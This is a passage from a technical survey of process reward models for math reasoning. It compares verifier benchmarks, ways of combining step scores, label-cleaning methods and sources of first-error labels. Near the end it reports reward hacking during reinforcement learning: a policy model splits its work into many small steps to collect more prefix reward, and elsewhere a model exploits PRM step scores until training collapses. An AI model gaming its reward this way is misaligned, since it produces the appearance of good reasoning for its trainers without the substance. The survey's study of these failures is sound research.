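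Zhang's group measured how well PRMs catch wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, using the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench. Averaged over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data had an accuracy of 3.8%, and the one trained on PRM800K had 38.2%. Yet their best-of-8 scores differed by only 0.6 points.

The second sign is the position of the lowest step score. When a solution's score is the product or the minimum of its step scores, the lowest one has the most influence on the ranking. In four published PRMs, including the original Math-Shepherd verifier, the lowest score was at the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so these PRMs were largely ranking solutions by their answers, as an ORM does.

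Completion-based training encourages this. Before the last step, a completer may still repair an error, so a flawed prefix can have a fairly high success rate. Once the solution has stated a wrong answer, the completer can no longer repair it, and the success rate is zero. Wrong solutions are therefore easiest to tell from right ones at the last step.

Best-of-8 does not measure the ability to find errors, as a comparison between an ORM and a PRM of the same size shows most clearly. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B is an ORM, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is the larger of the two verifiers that Zhang's group released. They scored 68.9 and 69.3 on best-of-8, but 38.9 and 78.3 on ProcessBench, where the ORM scored one prefix at a time.

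Best-of-8 also leaves little room for differences. In this experiment the majority vote reached 66.2% and pass@8 was 74.7%, so a perfect verifier would have beaten the vote by only 8.5 points. On GSM8K it would have gained 1.4 points. Problems that the model always or never solves don't affect the comparison.

### Combining the step scores

The right way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier ones are, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. A verifier trained on completions instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from each prefix. Its last score already reflects the whole solution, so multiplying in the earlier ones counts the same evidence again.

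Suppose such a verifier scores two four-step solutions to the same question:

| | Step scores | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answer | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first solution takes a difficult route and completes it. The verifier's score is close to 1 by the end, but the low scores on the early steps reduce both the product and the minimum. Only ranking by the last score selects the right solution. The product also penalises length, since eight steps scored 0.9 each give 0.43, while four give 0.66.

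Zhang and colleagues give this argument and report that the last score worked best for completion-trained verifiers, while the product or the minimum suited verifiers trained on human or judge labels. Their full best-of-8 results are more mixed:

| Verifier | Training labels | Last | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's, Math-Shepherd data | Completions | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Original Math-Shepherd | Completions | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
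| RLHFlow, Mistral data | Completions | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | Completions | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Zhang's, PRM800K | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Completions and judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The last score beat the product by 1.1 points for the verifier in the first row. For the other three verifiers trained on completions alone, it did slightly or clearly worse than the product. The 1.1-point advantage disappeared when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions (69.3 for the last score and 69.5 for the product).

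Hard labels may explain why the argument works less well in practice. A verifier trained on hard labels gives most sound steps a score near 1, so multiplying the scores does little harm. The argument should apply more strongly to soft labels, which stay low on the early steps of hard questions.

Luo and colleagues trained OmegaPRM's verifier on soft labels and multiplied the step scores. They cite the finding by Lightman's group that the product and the minimum perform about equally, but that group trained its verifier on human labels. OmegaPRM's weighted votes might have done better with the last step's score, which would be easy to check.

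Using only the last score turns the PRM into an ORM. The first-error labels then matter only through what the model learned from them. Zhang's group acknowledges that this departs from the purpose of a PRM.

Step scores can also guide a model while it is still writing. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate eight candidates for each step and kept the one the verifier scored highest. Accuracy over the same seven problem sets rose from 57.4% for a single attempt to 63.5% with their 7-billion-parameter verifier and 66.6% with their 72-billion-parameter one. Best-of-8 with the 72-billion-parameter ORM reached 66.5%, so scoring each step gave no real advantage here either.

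They suggest that always taking the best-looking step can lead to a dead end, and that predicting future success would guide such a search better. If so, completion-based labels could be useful in this setting because they estimate future success, even though this hurts performance on ProcessBench.

### What cleaner labels achieved

Three groups that cleaned their completion-based labels report large gains on ProcessBench. All three tested steps one by one instead of searching. The comparisons differ in how much else changed along with the labels:

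| Comparison | ProcessBench F1 | Same starting model? | Same solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie: raw labels, then fully cleaned | 30.4 → 57.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang: raw labels, then released 7B verifier | 40.1 → 73.5 | Yes | No |
| Ding: PRM800K, then SCAN | 56.5 → 59.1 | Yes | No |

The experiment by Xie and colleagues, from January 2026, is the best controlled. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 128,000 solutions each time, varying the labels. With ordinary hard labels from eight completions, the verifier's F1 was 30.4. Discounting completions that corrected errors in the prefix raised it to 44.3, and letting the verifier revise its labels over three rounds raised it to 57.4.

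The paper's F1 figures don't quite match its accuracies. Recalculating them from the accuracies gives 31.1, 47.0 and 57.7, which attributes some of the revision's improvement to the first correction instead. The revised verifier also had three extra rounds of training, and the paper doesn't report how much that training would have helped with the labels unchanged.

The paper also lists MATH-500 among the sources of its training problems. MATH-500 and the MATH portion of ProcessBench both draw their problems from the MATH test set, so some problems may appear in both. Any overlap would probably raise all three scores, which would distort comparisons with other groups' verifiers more than comparisons among the three.

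Xie's three verifiers each chose the best of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and reached 71.5%, 74.7% and 75.9% accuracy. A single attempt reached 72.7%, and the majority vote reached 75.8%. Choosing with the noisy verifier was therefore worse than using a single attempt. The best verifier's F1 was 27 points higher than the noisy one's, but it only matched the majority vote, which needs no training.

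Ding and colleagues report a gain of 39.2 points with SCAN, from 19.9 to 59.1. The lower score is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct before any training, prompted to judge the solutions itself. The gain therefore measures the effect of training a verifier at all, and most of it can't be credited to cleaning. But they also compared their remedies with ordinary labels on the same data, and report that softening the labels and dividing by the question's success rate each helped on both tests.

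Against the verifier trained on PRM800K, SCAN's advantage is 2.6 points, with 197,000 solutions compared with 264,000. All of it comes from the easier sets:

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| SCAN | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 59.1 |

On OlympiadBench, SCAN's verifier accepted 47.8% of sound solutions, while the verifier trained on PRM800K accepted 87.3%. Even after the cleaning, then, SCAN's verifier still often rejected sound solutions to hard problems. One reason may be that SCAN leaves out questions that the completer rarely solves, so the training data contains few hard problems.

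Zhang and colleagues trained their released verifiers on the 1.5 million examples left after consensus filtering. The 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter one scored 78.3, the highest score. The smaller verifier accepted 85.5% of sound OlympiadBench solutions and correctly located the first wrong step in 55.7% of flawed ones, so it avoided the weakness of the other two.

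Filtering can't explain the whole rise from 40.1, because on the 860,000 solutions it only raised the verifier's score to about 46.5, the same as the judge-trained verifier's. The larger dataset must have contributed much of the rest, but the paper doesn't separate its effect. The judge also brought in knowledge from a 72-billion-parameter model, which is why Ding's group leaves such verifiers out of its direct comparisons.

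Verifiers that were better at finding errors were again little better at choosing answers. Ding and colleagues tested Zhang's 7-billion-parameter verifier and SCAN's on the same set of solutions. Both reached 70.1% on best-of-8, although their ProcessBench scores are 14 points apart. Majority voting reached 68.7%.

Language models not trained as verifiers could do better still. In ProcessBench, published in December 2024, Zheng and colleagues prompted general models to read each solution and identify the first error. GPT-4o scored 61.9, the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini 87.9, while the best published PRM in their comparison scored 42.1. These scores are two years old and don't reflect what current models can do, but o1-mini, by writing out its reasoning before it answered, was already ahead of every verifier in this section.

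## When to use another source of first-error labels

Binary search relies on a model's ability to finish a solution rather than check one. That suited the models of June 2024, but later models, such as o1-mini, are also good at checking solutions. Someone planning a labelling run in late 2026 can choose among several other sources of first-error labels, most of which need less computation than binary search.

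### Asking a strong model to read the solution

The most direct alternative is an LLM judge. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a safeguard by having the judge, which they call a teacher, solve the problem first. A program compares the teacher's answer with the known one. If they match, the teacher reads the student model's solution, split into numbered sentences, and returns the number of the first sentence that contains a mistake. For the rectangle problem, the teacher would get 40, pass the check and return 5. They instruct the teacher not to count unusual but valid methods as mistakes, and to accept a step when in doubt.

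The group had experts mark the first mistake in 50 wrong solutions and compared three teachers with them. The strongest was a frontier model that the paper doesn't name. The last three columns give the share of solutions where the teacher's choice was within one sentence of the experts', depending on which reference solution it had:

| Teacher | Problems solved | Its own solution | A correct solution | A wrong solution |
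|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 93% | 82% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 68% | 57% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

The frontier model's labels were on average 1.2 sentences away from the experts', which is close given how often two people disagree on the exact step. The paper concludes that a correct reference helps to locate the mistake, but Qwen3-32B did better with its own, partly wrong solutions. With only 50 solutions, differences of ten points could be due to chance.

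The frontier model also disagreed with the answer checker on 9 of 100 solutions. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two rejected these solutions, but its counts make most sense if the frontier model rejected solutions with right answers. Some of those rejections may be correct. In one printed example, a student model counting three-digit numbers gets 325 instead of 350 and 125 instead of 100, but still reaches the correct total of 450. The frontier model found these errors, but binary search can't find errors of this kind.

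The paper doesn't report monetary costs, but by a rough estimate the judge is probably cheaper. A search over 16 steps takes 32 completions. If each covers half the solution on average, the completer writes the equivalent of 16 full solutions. A judge writes one solution of its own, which it can reuse for every attempt at that question, and an analysis of perhaps similar length. On these assumptions, the judge is cheaper unless its tokens cost more than eight times as much as the completer's. A judge that reasons at length before it answers could write enough extra tokens to cancel the saving.

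A strong teacher hardly needs the known answer, which binary search requires. When Peixuan Han and colleagues trained students on these labels without the answer check, average accuracy in mathematics fell by less than one point with the frontier model and by 1.4 to 2.6 points with the other two.

### Halving with a judge

A judge can also replace the completions inside a binary search. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 184 logs of failed attempts by groups of language-model agents to answer real-world questions. They looked for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The judge, GPT-4o, predicted which half of the log contained the mistake, then received only that half and predicted again. The table compares this with reading the whole log at once and with reading it step by step until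 the judge identifies a mistake. Short logs had at most 10 steps, and long ones had 5 to 130.

| Exact step found | Short logs, answer known | Short logs, answer unknown | Long logs, answer known | Long logs, answer unknown | Tokens per long log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
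| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% | – |

Binary search was about as accurate as reading step by step and used 40% as many tokens, but neither method was accurate enough to supply labels. A binary search of a 50-step log takes about six decisions. If those decisions are independent, a search that succeeds 7% of the time gets each one right only about 64% of the time.

These accuracies are out of date. Even o1 raised the step-by-step result on long logs from 7.9% to 13.8%, and current models are far stronger. Regardless of accuracy, binary search saves little when one call can cover the whole solution. It is most useful for records too long for the judge to read reliably in one pass.

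The question put to the judge could also be better, because showing only the chosen half removes context that the judge may need. Asking whether the solution up to the midpoint contains an error would keep the earlier context. Once one portion contained an error, every longer portion would too, as the search assumes, unless the solution retracted the mistake.

### Scoring positions without answers

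*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses neither known answers nor a stronger model. It writes a plus sign after every step before a candidate error and a minus sign after the error itself, then reads off how probable a language model finds those signs:

score(j) = log p⁺(1) + … + log p⁺(j − 1) + log p⁻(j)

Suppose the model's probabilities for a plus sign after the first five steps of the rectangle solution are 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.30. The probability that step 5 is the first error is then 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.70, or about 0.59, compared with 0.06 for step 4.

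The method scores several solutions in one long context, so earlier solutions and their proposed labels serve as examples for later ones. As a result, the score can become very high when every solution has the same label, regardless of where the errors are, and the researchers had to correct for this. They then trained a PRM to choose positions with high joint scores. Training took 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for ordinary training on human labels.

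The scoring model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the training data was PRM800K without its labels. On ProcessBench, the PRM's average F1 was about 48, compared with 37 for the same model scoring each solution separately. The PRM's score falls between those of the Qwen team's verifiers trained on completion-based labels (40.1) and human labels (56.5), although those started from a smaller model specialized for mathematics. The experiment also depended indirectly on human labels, because Lightman's group had used a PRM trained on them to select the solutions in PRM800K.

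In a best-of-8 test, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1%, and a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels in the same setup averaged 60.0%. All ten verifiers in the test scored within a point of each other, so the result is weak evidence of how the labels compare.

### Learning from final answers alone

Jia and colleagues skip step labels altogether. Their verifier gives each prefix a probability p of containing an error, and training compares a weighted average of these with the one fact that is known, whether the final answer is wrong:

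prediction = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Prefixes that look more suspicious get more weight, and a smaller α strengthens this effect. Suppose the verifier scores flagged prefixes of the rectangle solution 0.9 and the others 0.05. With α = 1, the prediction is 0.26 if it flags only the last prefix, 0.65 if it flags prefixes 5 to 8, and 0.90 if it flags all eight. The target for a wrong solution is 1, so training on this solution alone would lead the verifier to flag every prefix. Correct solutions prevent this because their target is 0 and many of them begin with the same valid steps.

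The group first tried using just the highest probability. The verifier soon flagged only the last prefix of each wrong solution, which made it an ORM in practice.

This work includes a rare direct comparison with a system that uses binary search. Jia's group ran an open-source version of OmegaPRM on the same problems, with 16 completions per test. The first two result columns are averages over the four ProcessBench sets for the 7-billion-parameter verifiers:

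| Training signal | First error found | Sound solutions accepted | F1, 7B | F1, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step hard labels (Math-Shepherd) | 18.0% | 94.7% | 27.8 | 21.8 |
| The same data with a ranking loss (PQM) | 25.2% | 82.2% | 38.1 | 30.2 |
| Binary search, soft labels (OmegaPRM) | 24.2% | 48.8% | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| Final answers only | 27.8% | 88.3% | 40.2 | 37.6 |

The OmegaPRM verifier found nearly as many errors as the one trained on final answers, but rejected half of the sound solutions. The likely cause is soft labels from a weak completer, MetaMath-Llemma-7B, which would often fail to reach the right answer from sound prefixes and so give them low labels. The result is therefore stronger evidence against combining soft labels with a weak completer than against binary search. The loss also matters a lot, since PQM used the same completion-based data as the first row and scored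 within about two points of the best 7B result.

To test the method without the noise from solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps, the group reduced PRM800K's step labels to one label per solution, marking whether it contained any error. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on these labels scored 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to one trained on the full step labels. Replacing 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still marked correct lowered the score only to 62.0. But labelling whole solutions this accurately takes people about as much work as labelling steps.

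### Reasoning that goes wrong and recovers

Suppose the rectangle solution continues after step 8. In step 9, the model checks its width of 4.5, gets a perimeter of 24 and flags an error. In step 10, it corrects the width to 5 and the length to 8. In step 11, it multiplies them and writes 45.

The first error is still at step 5, but the mistake that makes the answer wrong is at step 11. Which one binary search returns depends on the completer. If the completer never recovers from the slip at step 5, the test there fails and the search eventually returns that step. If the completer usually corrects the slip, as this model did, the tests at steps 5, 8, 9 and 10 succeed and the search returns step 11. Neither position shows that steps 9 and 10 are sound.

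Yang and colleagues label steps as correct again after a recovery, and call this rule error cessation. They also use error propagation, which labels a step as wrong if it builds on a mistake. Under these two rules, steps 5 to 8 get 0, steps 9 and 10 get 1, and step 11 gets 0.

The group put these rules into a prompt for o1. Human annotators approved 96.3% of its step judgments, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The annotators could see each verdict and its explanation, which may have made them more likely to agree. Completions were less consistent on this kind of reasoning. Two completers gave the same hard label to only 79% of steps and agreed less on longer solutions.

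Training on the labels after the first error helped a little. When the verifier chose among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, training on all the labels gave 79.2% accuracy, and stopping at the first error gave 78.0%. Adding more solutions to make up for the discarded labels raised the 78.0% to 79.2%. On AIME 2024, training on all the labels did better than both alternatives, but by only one or two of the 30 problems. The later labels seem to help mainly by providing more training data per solution.

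Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build recovery into the verifier instead. For each step it predicts a break probability, that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a repair probability, that it fixes flawed reasoning. If g is the probability that the reasoning is currently sound, then

gₜ = gₜ₋₁ × (1 − breakₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁) × repairₜ

If g is 0.95, a step with a break probability of 0.8 and no chance of repair lowers g to 0.19. A later step with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9 raises it to 0.91.

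Training uses a fifth of PRM800K's human labels and a larger set of final-answer labels. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so the verifier has to learn about repairs from the final-answer labels. Gan and colleagues report that the verifier improves on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% in beam search, where it guides a model as the model writes, and 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

Other methods change which steps count as errors. Cliff's prompt tells the teacher never to flag a failed attempt that the student later corrects, so the teacher should return step 11 for the longer rectangle solution. Jia's group proposes removing retracted steps before scoring the rest, but hasn't tested this.

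### Rewarding the sound part of a wrong solution

First-error labels now also help train the models that write solutions. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples a group of solutions to each question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If a solution's final answer is wrong, GRPO lowers the probability of every step in it, including the correct ones, and there is no training signal if every answer in the group is wrong.

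A PRM's step scores give more detailed rewards, but the model being trained can learn to exploit them. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 iterations when the rewards came from a PRM trained on human labels. It ran to the end with the unsupervised PRM, but training of Qwen2.5-7B eventually failed with both PRMs.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use only the position of the first error. Their method, VPPO, gives a right solution a reward of 1 and the sound prefix of a wrong one a reward of 0.5. Suppose one of two attempts at the rectangle is right and the other has its first error halfway through. The wrong attempt averages 0.25 over its length, so the group average is 0.625. Subtracting it gives these training signals, where positive values make a step more likely:

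| | GRPO, without its scaling | VPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right solution | +0.5 | +0.375 |
| Wrong solution, sound half | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Wrong solution, rest | −0.5 | −0.625 |
| Both attempts wrong, sound halves | 0 | +0.25 |
| Both attempts wrong, rest | 0 | −0.25 |

Of 3,000 wrong solutions that the group examined, 88% had at least one sound step, and on average the sound prefix made up 34% of the steps. The group also found eight AIME 2025 questions that a model failed in all 32 attempts but solved at least once when it continued from a sound prefix of a failed attempt. Part of this could be luck, since the model had up to 1,024 further attempts at each question (32 continuations from each of up to 32 prefixes).

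VPPO locates errors with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which made each training step only about 10% longer. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.4% accuracy over eight benchmarks with VPPO and 33.7% with GRPO. The gains for two other models were 1.4 and 1.9 points.

Rewarding prefixes led to a new form of reward hacking, in which the model split its work into many small steps so that more text counted as correct before the error. Liu and colleagues stopped this by withholding reward from the end of the prefix, over a length equal to that of the question. This should also limit the damage when the PRM places the error slightly too late.

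Cliff avoids the problem by reducing the penalty on the sound prefix instead of rewarding it. When the prefix was given a full reward, solutions grew from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens on average and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.0%. Most of Cliff's gain over plain GRPO came from locating the first mistake. Plain GRPO brought the same student, Qwen3-4B, to 61.7%. The student reached 62.4% when the frontier model judged only whole solutions, and 65.7% when it also located the first mistake.

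### Choosing a source

With access to a strong model, a judge is the better default in late 2026. Completions can still help to check its labels, as in consensus filtering. Other sources are preferable under narrower conditions:

| Source | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong LLM judge | A model that can solve most of the problems | The verifier has to recognise wrong steps, including those behind right answers |
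| Binary search with completions | Known answers and a completer that sometimes succeeds | Only a small model is available, or the verifier should predict that model's success |
| Halving with a judge | A judge that can assess part of a record | The record is too long to read reliably in one pass |
| Token probabilities | An open model with a long context and fair judgment | There are no known answers and no stronger model to ask |
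| Final answers only | Known answers and many right and wrong solutions | There is no budget for completions or a judge |
| Judge with propagation and cessation rules | A strong reasoning model | Solutions often backtrack and recover |
| Human labels | Expert readers and time | The labels will serve as a test set, or the problems are too hard for the judge |
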